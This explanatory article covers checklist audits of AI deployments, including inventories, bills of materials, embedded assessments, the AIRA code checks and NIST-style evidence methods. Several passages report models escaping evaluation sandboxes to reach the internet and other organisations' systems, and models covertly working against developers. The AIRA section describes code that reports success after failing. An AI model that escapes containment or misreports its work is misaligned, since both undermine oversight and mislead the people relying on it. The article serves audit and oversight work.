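# Checklist Audits of AI Deployments and Their Infrastructure

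## What a checklist audit of an AI deployment is

A checklist audit of an AI deployment is an examination of an AI system that people are already using. The auditor checks the model version, servers, prompts, permissions, logs and tests against a written list of conditions, and passes or fails each part. The method comes from aviation, surgery and software engineering. Outside examination of AI companies' controls became a political issue in the autumn of 2026, when six large developers promised the White House that they would bring in external auditors.

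### The parts of a deployment

A company might give its staff an assistant that can read shared files and send email. An employee asks it to summarize a contract and email the summary to the company's lawyer. The request goes to a server, where serving software runs one version of a language model. Before the model receives the request, surrounding software adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) and a list of available tools, here a file search and a mail sender. The model outputs a request to search for the contract. The surrounding software checks whether the assistant may open that folder, runs the search and passes the text back. The model then drafts the summary and requests the mail tool, and the software either sends the message or holds it until the employee approves. A log records every step. The company also keeps a set of test requests, which it runs before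 changing anything, and a written procedure for cutting off the assistant's access in an emergency.

The *deployment* is all of this together, meaning an AI model and everything that puts it to use for particular users, including staff procedures. A *component* is one part that an auditor can identify and inspect separately, such as the log or the mail tool's access rights. The *supporting infrastructure* is every component except the model. The *harness* is the software layer that gives the model its tools, passes messages and controls which actions it may take. If another company runs the same model in its own harness, with different tools and permissions, that is a different deployment, and an audit that finds no problems in one is weak evidence about the other.

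A *check* is one entry on the checklist. It specifies an object, a condition the object must meet, and the evidence that determines whether it does. For the mail tool, the object might be the credential the assistant uses to log in to the mail server. The condition is that this credential allows sending only to staff and the law firm. The evidence is the server's settings, plus a trial message to some other address, which the server should refuse. "The assistant handles email safely" is not a check, because two auditors could study the same assistant, disagree, and have no agreed way to settle it.

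An *aggregate metric* is a single figure that averages results over many tasks, requests or users. Suppose the company runs 500 test requests and the assistant completes 480 of them, a score of 96%. That score is useful for choosing between two model versions. But if the assistant's credential can send mail to anyone, the score won't reflect this unless one of the 500 requests happens to try a forbidden address. Even then, a single failure changes the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

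Developers have begun to describe the whole setup when they report a score. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends disclosing the system tested, its tool access and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the steps taken to validate the result.

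### What makes an examination an audit

An audit has stated criteria, evidence, a verdict and some independence from the people who built the system. The criteria have to be set first, because the same evidence can support opposite verdicts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that parts of the US criminal justice system use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organization ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it wrongly marked as high risk, and concluded that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. The two sides could disagree without disputing each other's data because they had never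 agreed on what would count as a failure.

An auditor's independence is a matter of degree. A colleague from another team is more independent than the engineer who set up the mail server, but less independent than an outsider whom the company neither pays nor chooses.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It yields a score, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough and whether the tasks resemble the system's actual work. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, skilled people try to make a system fail by any route they can find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how a US government team attacked ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, in 2025 and found two vulnerabilities. Such testers can find faults that no checklist author imagined. But if they find nothing, it is hard to know which parts they covered,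 whereas a completed checklist shows what the auditor did and did not examine.

Monitoring is harder to separate from auditing. It follows a running system with no fixed end and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Vadlamani and colleagues deliberately merge the two. They define auditing as a statistical problem in which the auditor continuously estimates the risk that a deployed system is violating a constraint, such as a fairness or safety requirement, and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. They do this because data, users and the systems themselves keep changing after release, so a verdict becomes outdated. That is a fair objection to any one-time audit. Their statistical approach best suits properties that show up only across many outcomes, such as unequal error rates. But an auditor can check directly whether a credential can send mail outside the company on a given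 day. For a checklist, the older sense of "audit" works better, meaning a dated examination that ends in a verdict and that someone repeats after changes. The auditor can then inspect monitoring as another component by triggering the alarm and checking whether anybody responds.

Vadlamani and colleagues sort audits into six kinds, following categories from a report by NIST, the US standards agency:

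- Functional audits cover whether the system still performs as intended after release.
- Operational audits cover the infrastructure underneath, including data pipelines, logging and uptime.
- Human-AI interaction audits cover how people understand, trust and act on the outputs.
- Safety and security audits cover resistance to misuse and attack.
- Compliance audits cover laws, regulations and the organization's own policies.
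- Large-scale impact audits cover effects across populations and institutions.

In a functional audit of the office assistant, an auditor would check a sample of its summaries for accuracy. In an operational audit, the auditor would confirm that the server runs the model version the company approved and that the log contains every tool call. A checklist audit of a deployment is mostly operational, though its checks on permissions belong to security and its checks on the approval step belong to human-AI interaction. Vadlamani and colleagues justify the operational category by arguing that failures can come from parts other than the model, or from how subsystems fit together. Their position paper doesn't count how often this happens.

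Recent incidents show that models can act outside the limits of their test environments. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that two outside testing partners had identified cases in which test configurations and controls, combined with more capable models, let model activity go beyond the intended boundaries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Benchmark scores for these models don't show whether the test network was closed.

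### Origins in aviation, surgery and code inspection

In October 1935 Boeing's prototype Model 299 bomber crashed at Wright Field in Ohio because the crew had taken off with the control surfaces still locked. Army pilots responded by writing short checklists for each phase of a flight. Surgery adopted the idea much later, and in 2008 the World Health Organization issued a 19-item list for operating teams to go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Both lists cover steps that experts know but sometimes skip, and researchers have since tested in experiments how much such lists help.

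Software engineering has a version that looks for defects in a product, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in a 1976 article, *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development*. A small team, typically a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, checks all of a program's logic against a list of common error types and records the errors it finds. The programmer fixes them afterward, and the moderator verifies the fixes before the work moves on. Like Fagan's procedure, an audit of an AI deployment requires checking everything and confirming repairs, but many of the things it checks are settings, access rights and staff habits, which can change overnight without anyone editing code.

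### Who audits

In Vadlamani and colleagues' terms, internal teams usually have white-box access, a full view of the model and its training. Trusted third parties typically have grey-box access, meaning documents and controlled tests, and regulators have grey-box or white-box access. Outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access, which lets them send inputs and observe outputs. A customer that builds an assistant on another company's model doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It can read every prompt, permission and log entry that it controls, but it can't inspect the model or the vendor's servers. It can settle some checklist entries alone, but for others it must rely largely on what the vendor tells it.

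Outside assessors have mostly examined models. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, but the time allowed can be very short. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, evaluators often need 20 business days or more.

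According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organization GovAI in September 2026, third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. As a remedy, GovAI proposes embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It recommends starting with three areas: the monitoring of internal agents (models that carry out tasks through tools over many steps), the security controls and permissions of those agents, and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The first two are supporting infrastructure.

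Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote adoption of Anthropic's tools, so the firm with close access may have a conflict of interest.

### The White House Accord and OpenAI's four assessors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and prevent the models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team verifies that the controls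 work and that the problems it finds are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports from all of them.

On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date. This order is awkward for an audit because the deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the one for the standards. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six auditors could apply six different lists.

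By then OpenAI had made its own agreements with four organizations. It announced them on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and linked them to the accord. The subjects and access described below come from the announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
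|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to debug training runs and improve alignment | Researchers on site, analyzing model internals with Goodfire's own platform |
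| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records for that one run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

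The terms vary between auditors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The board's safety committee will get the full version, and Transluce will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI declined.

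In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". The agreements fall short of that, and Transluce, one of the assessors, states that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio carried the story as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. METR wrote in October that independent researchers would ideally have the codebase and infrastructure access of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's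 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the statement; the article is critical, and the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.

Of GovAI's three areas, the four agreements cover alignment best and monitoring in part. The permissions and security controls of internal agents are not the stated subject of any of them. According to thezvi, none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices either.

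Wider access takes up a developer's time and exposes its secrets, so the case for it depends on whether inspecting every part finds faults that overall scores miss. For example, if a fault ruins one request in every hundred, the office assistant's score falls from 96% to about 95%. On a test of 500 independent requests, the standard error of that score is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 500), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the drop is hard to distinguish from chance. But an inspector can also find every listed component sound and still miss a fault in how they work together, or one that nobody thought to list.

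## Choosing the components and writing the checks

An auditor starts with an inventory of the deployment's components. If a component isn't on the list, nobody writes a check for it, samples it or takes responsibility for repairing it. Suppose a deployment has 50 components and faults are equally likely in all of them. An auditor who lists 45 and finds 80% of the faults in those will find 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the total. The real figure is probably lower, since staff who forgot to mention a component may also have forgotten to maintain it.

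### Making the inventory

For the office assistant, the auditor can follow one request from the employee's screen to the sent email and list each component that handles it, along with its supplier: the model version, the serving software and its machines, the system prompt, the file search and mail sender, the credentials they use, the file store, and the log. The list should also include components that an ordinary request doesn't use, such as the test requests, the program that scores them, and any backup model that takes over during an outage.

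Staff will leave components off their list, so the auditor compares it with records that other people keep for other reasons, such as supplier invoices, the login system's credentials and network logs. For example, under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the auditor compares the inventory of AI tools and plugins with plugin directories, partnership agreements, permission models and data-flow diagrams. At a company that trains models, the auditor follows the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and compares the model inventory with training job logs and deployment pipelines. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) have the auditor check whether the company has any process for detecting "shadow" AI, meaning services that employees use without approval.

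Comparing two separate records also gives a rough estimate of how many components both missed. Suppose staff name 40 components, the network and login records show 36, and 32 appear in both, so the auditor knows of 44. Staff named 32 of the 36 components in the other records, or 89%. If the two sources are independent, the 40 that staff named should also be about 89% of the total. That puts the total at about 45, so about one component is still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low when the same cause hides a component from both sources, such as when an employee runs a tool on a personal laptop.

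A *bill of materials* is an inventory stored in a structured file that software can read. Manufacturers used such lists for physical parts, and software companies adopted them for the libraries in a program. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI.

CycloneDX is a project of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and Ecma International publishes it as a standard. The project's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first issued in March 2026, covers the model's identity and architecture, its datasets, prompt templates, hardware, software, test results and intended use. In a sample entry for Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba, the version field holds a 40-character code that identifies one exact state of the model's files. An auditor who records only a model's name can't tell which files are running, because one name can cover several. The guide also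 includes a single repository with four compressed copies of the same Qwen model, and it lists each copy as a separate entry.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group with more than 90 participants spent about three years adding AI to SPDX, a format from the Linux Foundation. The group considered 103 candidate fields and required few of them so that companies would adopt the format. The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 has 20 fields, five of them required, and the dataset profile has 18, six of them required. Practitioners interviewed for the paper also wanted fields for configuration and deployment. The group postponed those to version 3.1 because the information is hard to capture, but this information matters most when auditing a deployment.

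In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum list for AI systems to supplement the general list for software. It has 50 elements in seven clusters: the file itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. One element is a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents of a model file. An auditor can recompute it on the server, and a different result means the file has changed. A customer that reaches a model over the internet has no file to hash, so the working group wants the entry marked as unknown.

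The G7 list has no separate element for system prompts, and access controls appear only as an example of a security control. The group considered adding the system's level of autonomy but left it out, noting that countries may handle it differently. It also warned that a bill of materials doesn't secure anything unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Many AI bills of materials have large gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 of them, generated from models on Hugging Face. The files followed the format and consistently included the required fields, but intended use, technical limitations and safety-risk assessments were often missing or thin. A generator can collect only information that somebody has documented. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a trial at a large software company in which automatic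 collection filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models. Few tools produce these files to the SPDX 3.0 standard, according to *AIGen* (D'Amici, 2026), which presents one.

Agents need entries that software inventories and model descriptions don't normally contain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that adds system prompts, initial memory contents and connected tool servers. Its sample entry for a file manager lists the version, a hash and the permissions (read one folder, write to another). The version alone isn't enough, as *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains, because a tool server gives the agent names and plain-language descriptions of its tools, which the agent uses to plan. A supplier could change what an agent does by rewording a description, so the inventory should include the names and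 descriptions.

### Assigning responsibility

The company that trained the model, the company that built the assistant and the company that uses it can each fix different faults. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing, built its AI Controls Matrix around this division. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and a 320-question questionnaire. The matrix has implementation guidance for five roles: model provider, application provider, AI customer, cloud provider, and provider of services between models and applications.

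Control AIS-11, whose full specification is "Establish security boundaries for agents," shows how the work divides. At a model provider, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor find out whether the model supports agent-like behavior such as planning and calling other programs. The auditor then examines the model's refusals and output filters, and checks whether the documentation explains the model's limits to the companies that build on it. The provider should also be able to detect unusual patterns of use.

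At the application provider, the auditor asks for a list of the agents, the programs each may call and the actions each may take. The auditor then checks how the list is enforced, for example by a filter that blocks any call outside it. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants the auditor to search the logs for unapproved tool calls and confirm that violations lead to an investigation. In sensitive areas, the auditor checks whether users can override the agent or must confirm its steps.

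A customer's auditor looks mostly at people and paperwork. The Cloud Security Alliance lists an acceptable-use policy that covers agents, employee training, approval of each tool after a risk assessment, monitoring of use, and a requirement that vendors document their agents' features and controls. A customer could pass all of these checks while the assistant's mail credential allowed it to write to anyone, because none of them tests the boundary itself. The auditor examines the credential under another control, AIS-02, to determine whether access rights are as narrow as the work allows. The auditor therefore has to check each component against every control that applies to it. If the company built the assistant, it is an application provider as well as a customer, and both sets of guidelines apply.

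Within a company, each check also needs an owner with the authority to fix the problems it reveals. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, matches each recommended step to the teams most likely to carry it out. It avoids prescribing job titles because companies organize themselves differently. An audit of one company can name a specific person.

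### Where checks come from

Laws and standards are the most common starting point. *Checklist for AI Auditing* ties most of its groups of questions to articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The European Data Protection Board commissioned the checklist from Galdon Clavell, received it in January 2023 and published it in 2024, but it is not the Board's official position. Article 5.2 of the GDPR requires an organization to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law's principles. The checklist turns this into questions about whether the AI component has a name, version and creation date, whether a digital signature protects its code, and whether a version history exists.

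A checklist based only on the law would leave out much of the infrastructure. According to Bregkou, the Alliance compared its 247 controls with the EU AI Act and found that the Act fully covers 50, partly covers 112 and doesn't cover 85. The Act requires transparency, risk assessment and human oversight, but it doesn't prescribe encryption or security measures for data centers and staff computers.

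Past incidents suggest checks for faults that have already happened, as the 1935 bomber crash did for locked control surfaces. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from evaluation environments, so an obvious check for any test system is to try to connect to an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the network blocks the attempt. These checks are easy to justify to a busy engineer. But companies don't publish every incident, and a new type of system has no past incidents to draw on.

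Hazard analysis is a way to find failures before they happen. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, which the US military adopted in the 1940s, analysts go through the components one at a time and write down how each could fail, why, and with what result. They then rate three things from 1 to 10: how severe the result would be, how often the cause is likely to occur, and how hard the failure would be to detect before it did harm. The product of the ratings is the *risk priority number*. Here is a row for the office assistant, with invented ratings:

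| Component and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail credential: lets the assistant write to staff and the law firm | Accepts any recipient | An administrator reused a general mail account during setup | A confidential contract reaches an outsider | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |

The row leads to a check, a script that tries a forbidden address every night. This would make the failure much easier to detect, so the last rating might fall from 8 to 2, which would lower the product to 72. The severity stays at 9 because a leaked contract does the same damage no matter how soon somebody notices.

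Multiplying the ratings is the weak part of the method, because they are ranks and an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. A catastrophic failure rated 10, 2 and 5 scores 100, while a minor nuisance rated 4, 5 and 6 scores 120. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with tables that give priority to severity. An auditor can do the same by writing checks for every severe failure first and using the other ratings to order the rest. Analysts also examine components one at a time, so they can miss hazards that come from interactions between them.

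### AIRA, a checklist built on a hypothesis

Auditors can also derive checks from a theory of how a particular kind of system fails. *AIRA* (Parris, April 2026) starts from the idea that AI-written code tends to hide its failures. Developers train coding models partly on human ratings, and raters score a program that crashes lower than one that returns a slightly wrong answer. Training may therefore favor code that keeps running and reports success after something has gone wrong. Parris calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis and derives from it the 15 checks in the AI-Induced Risk Audit (AIRA).

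The first check, C01, is for code that returns a success message after a critical operation has failed. In the paper's example, a function tries to save some data. If saving fails, the function writes a warning to a log and still returns "ok". In the office assistant, the employee might learn that a contract was safely filed when the file store had rejected it. Several other checks follow the same idea:

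- C02 covers audit records that the system can lose without stopping or raising an alarm.
- C03 covers code that catches every kind of error and discards it.
- C09 covers safeguards that are weaker in development or test environments.
- C14 covers test suites that exercise successful operations much more than failures.
- C15 covers repeated attempts with no protection against doing the job twice. A mail tool might send a contract, fail to receive the confirmation and send it again.

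A program that reads the code without running it can settle 13 of the 15 checks, but C07 and C12 need a person. C07 covers two routes through the software that should follow the same rule but now apply it differently, such as a web version and a phone version with different limits on recipients. C12 checks whether an output can be traced to its source. Both require comparing the meaning of code across a whole project, which AIRA's scanner can't yet do, so it returns "unknown". On critical paths, Parris treats that result as a provisional failure until someone has reviewed the code.

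Parris tested the hypothesis by scanning public code. A pilot compared 300 files attributed to AI with 300 written by people. The AI files averaged 0.267 high-severity findings each, and the human files averaged 0.203. The AI rate was much higher in JavaScript and almost the same in Python. The human rate was higher in TypeScript, but one file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in that human sample. Parris then built a new human sample, matched the files by language and size, and allowed no more than four from any project. With 955 files on each side, the rates were 0.435 for AI and 0.242 for people, a ratio of 1.8. AI had the higher rate in all three languages.

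The results for individual checks are more useful to an auditor. AI-attributed files failed the error-handling check (C03) 263 times, compared with 185 for human files. But human files failed the check for unsupervised background tasks more often, 96 times compared with 80, and the two groups were about equal on several other checks. An auditor with limited time to review AI-written code would start with its error handling.

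These are counts of suspicious patterns. Parris points out that some are acceptable in context and that the severity ratings follow rules of thumb, so the ratio of 1.8 doesn't mean 1.8 times as many real failures. The files also weren't matched by type of software, and the comparison can't show that human ratings are the cause. To test that, Parris proposes comparing code from the same model before and after training on human feedback.

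Parris also gave three files to a language model to review. Two of them had failed 7 and 8 of the scanner's checks, and the model passed them on all of those checks. The third had failed 7, and the model passed it on 2 of them. Parris sees the same tendency to overlook failure here, and takes it as a reason to keep language models out of the main scanner. The test was very small and used only one model, and nobody established which disputed findings were real defects.

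### Wording an entry

Many published entries are too vague to settle. One question in Galdon Clavell's checklist is whether human supervision mechanisms exist to ensure that results are free of bias. Almost any company could answer yes. A shorter version, common in company policies, is "Is there human oversight?" For the office assistant, an auditor could replace it with this:

- Object: the mail tool in the version that employees now use.
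- Condition: no message leaves for an outside address until an employee has approved its exact text and recipient.
- Evidence: three trial messages, of which the auditor leaves one unapproved, rejects one, and changes the recipient of one after approval, all of which the server must hold back; and the past month's log, in which every outside message must have an earlier approval.
- Owner: the head of office systems, who must report a repair within five working days.

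The third trial message is there because software sometimes records that a person clicked "approve" without recording what the person saw.

The rewritten entry still covers only part of what most people mean by oversight. An employee who approves 50 messages a day may stop reading them, so whether employees read the drafts needs a separate check with its own evidence. For instance, the auditor could, with the company's permission, put ten drafts with an obviously wrong recipient into the queue over a month and require employees to reject at least nine. With separate checks, the auditor can also pass the software and fail the working practice, which is useful because different people are responsible for them and their problems need different fixes.

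### Length, detail and sampling

There is already too much guidance on AI for anyone to apply in full. Crichton and colleagues report that researchers at the Georgetown center collected 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents and condensed them to 258. Even that is a long list to work through by hand. If a deployment has 60 components with ten checks each, and each check takes 15 minutes, one auditor needs 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. A script can compare settings in seconds and repeat the comparison after every change. It makes sense to automate as many checks as possible and keep people for those that require judgment, such as AIRA's C07.

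Broad entries make a checklist look shorter than it is. The Cloud Security Alliance's control on sandboxing (running tools in an isolated environment) has one step for application providers that covers eight mechanisms, including time limits, network restrictions and file access. An auditor who finds only seven in place cannot accurately mark the step as a pass or a fail. It is better to split an entry until one body of evidence can settle it and one owner can fix any failure.

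A check can also be too detailed. One that names a specific setting in a specific file becomes useless when an engineer renames the file, and Crichton and colleagues warn that the more granular recommendations change over time. The condition in the mail example describes a result instead, that the server holds the message back, and the auditor can look up the current settings each time as part of the evidence.

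Whether to inspect everything depends mainly on how alike the items are. Suppose that one of 60 tools has the wrong permissions. An auditor who picks 15 at random has only a 25% chance of including it, and learns little about the others, because each has its own settings. The auditor should therefore inspect every distinct component, especially those that could cause serious harm. Sampling works better for log entries. If 1% of a very large number of outside messages lack an approval, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For identical servers built from one template, a script can compare the hashes of all of them, and a person can examine a few closely.

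The Alliance recommends sorting AI tools by risk and then taking a representative sample based on those levels. This lets auditors focus on the riskiest tools, but they then have to weight the results to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose an auditor inspects all 10 high-risk tools and a random 5 of the 50 low-risk ones, and finds 3 faulty high-risk tools and 1 faulty low-risk tool. The raw failure rate is 4 in 15, or 27%. But each low-risk tool in the sample represents ten, so the best estimate for the whole deployment is 13 in 60, or 22%. That estimate is very uncertain because the auditor inspected only five low-risk tools.

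### What the published lists cover

Galdon Clavell's checklist is strongest on data, bias, legal grounds and the right to contest a decision. It is for systems that rank people, recognize images, process language or make decisions from known data sources. Agents that act through tools are outside its focus.

OWASP's best-known lists start from attacks. Its 2025 Top 10 for applications built on large language models includes *prompt injection* (hostile instructions in text the model reads) and *excessive agency* (more permissions or independence than a system's work needs). A separate Top 10 for agents, published in December 2025, adds the misuse of tools and insecure messages between agents. Both lists describe risks and give advice on prevention, so an auditor still has to write the conditions and choose the evidence.

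AIUC-1 is a certification standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Bregkou reports that 104 of the Alliance's 247 controls have no counterpart in the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of those to older security certifications. The remaining seven include a control on separating users' instructions from the system's own, tests of the response to AI incidents, and a bill of materials for the service. The Alliance made this comparison itself, measuring AIUC-1 against its own matrix.

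| List | Main coverage | What a deployment audit must add |
|---|---|---|
| Galdon Clavell's checklist | Data, bias, documentation, legal duties | Agents' tools and permissions, system prompts |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Risks from attackers and excessive permissions | Pass conditions, evidence, most faults that involve no attacker |
| AI Controls Matrix | Security and governance in 18 domains, by role | Precise thresholds, which are largely left to the auditor's judgment |
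| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability of agents | Physical security, staffing and business continuity |
| AIRA | Code that conceals its failures | Security flaws, most faults that span several files, settings, staff procedures |

None of these lists could contain the rule that the office assistant may write only to staff and one law firm. Several of them cover the general subject, under excessive agency or narrow access rights, but the auditor has to get the specific rule from the company.

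## From evidence to a verdict

The company has told the auditor that the assistant may write only to staff and one law firm. The auditor still has to gather evidence on whether this rule holds, and then decide what the results of all the checks mean for the whole deployment.

### Three ways to gather evidence

NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A*, a guide to assessing the security of US government computer systems, gives assessors three methods. They *examine* documents, settings, logs or procedures in progress, and they *interview* staff. They also *test* part of the system by operating it under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. The fifth revision, by Pillitteri, replaced the 2014 fourth revision in 2022 and kept the three methods.

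In NIST's sample procedure for backups, the assessor reads the contingency plan and the backup logs, questions the people who make the backups, and tests the backup process. NIST also splits the backup control into small statements that the assessor judges separately. One is that the organization has set a frequency for backing up users' data, and another is that it makes backups that often. An organization that set a frequency but made no backups would pass the first and fail the second.

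For the office assistant's mail credential, examining means looking at the mail server's settings. A rule in the settings covers every possible recipient, not just the addresses an auditor would try with trial messages. But the auditor may be reading a file that the server no longer loads, or may overlook a second setting that overrides the first. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* also distinguishes reading documents from inspecting a mechanism directly or watching people carry out a procedure. Accepting a screenshot from the office systems team counts only as reading a document.

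A trial message to a forbidden address goes through every setting that applies, including any the auditor overlooked. The result holds only for that address on that day. Tests that involve the language model are harder to interpret because its output can differ from run to run. Suppose the assistant would attempt a forbidden message in 2% of runs. Twenty trials would then show no attempts about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). To check the permission, the auditor should skip the model and send the trial message directly with the assistant's credential. Running requests through the model is useful for estimating how often it attempts a forbidden message.

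NIST warns that some assessment procedures can disrupt a running system or take a component offline. The auditor can test a copy instead, but then has to confirm that the copy has the same settings as the original. AIRA's check C09 covers safeguards that are weaker in test environments.

Interviews can uncover things that no file records, such as who actually answers the alarm at night or why an administrator widened a permission. NIST's glossary lists leading the assessor to other evidence as one purpose of an interview, and this may be the best use of one. For example, if an administrator mentions an old shared mail account, the auditor can look it up. The answers themselves are weak proof, because people may describe the official procedure instead of what they do, or may be wrong.

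NIST grades each method by depth (how closely the assessor looks) and coverage (how many items or people the assessor includes). The levels for both are basic, focused and comprehensive. An audit report should state both depth and coverage, because "We tested the permissions" could mean sending one message through one tool or a hundred messages through all of them. For systems that an outside supplier runs, NIST has assessors review the contracts and any assessments by others. A company that rents its model will often be limited to this kind of review.

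Each statement then gets one of two findings, "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second covers both controls that appear faulty and controls the assessor couldn't get enough information about. A mail server that accepts forbidden recipients would get the same finding as one whose log somebody deleted, though the two problems need different repairs. The assessor has to explain the difference in the report, but someone who reads only the findings won't see it.

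### Claims that records can settle

A newer method keeps missing evidence separate from failure. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, starts from statements that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". An auditor can check a statement like this only if it fixes four things before anyone looks at the records:

- the policy that applies, and which version of it;
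- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage. Zhao adapted the idea from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, which requires practitioners to ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept a job.

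A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

The rewritten oversight check for the office assistant relied partly on the past month's log but didn't specify what produces that log. If the assistant's own harness records both the messages and the approvals, the auditor relies on the software under audit to report its own violations.

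### One email claim in five states

Zhao shows how verdicts are reached through a teaching example with invented records, for which no agent ran. In the example, a firm has an agent that may read one folder, summarize it and email documents. Zhao turns the firm's statement about external email into the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from March 1 to March 31, 2026, met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

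The new claim is narrower than the firm's original sentence. For example, it doesn't cover a case where the agent pastes a confidential contract into the body of an email and attaches nothing.

Three separate systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log. An authorization server issues the grants and logs them. Every outside email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs each delivery and computes the attachment's hash.

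In State A, the auditor has only the configuration. Its settings include an approval step, and its tool list lets the agent email any outside address, although the agent's work involves just one law firm. The auditor can therefore report an overly broad permission. But the configuration doesn't record emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.

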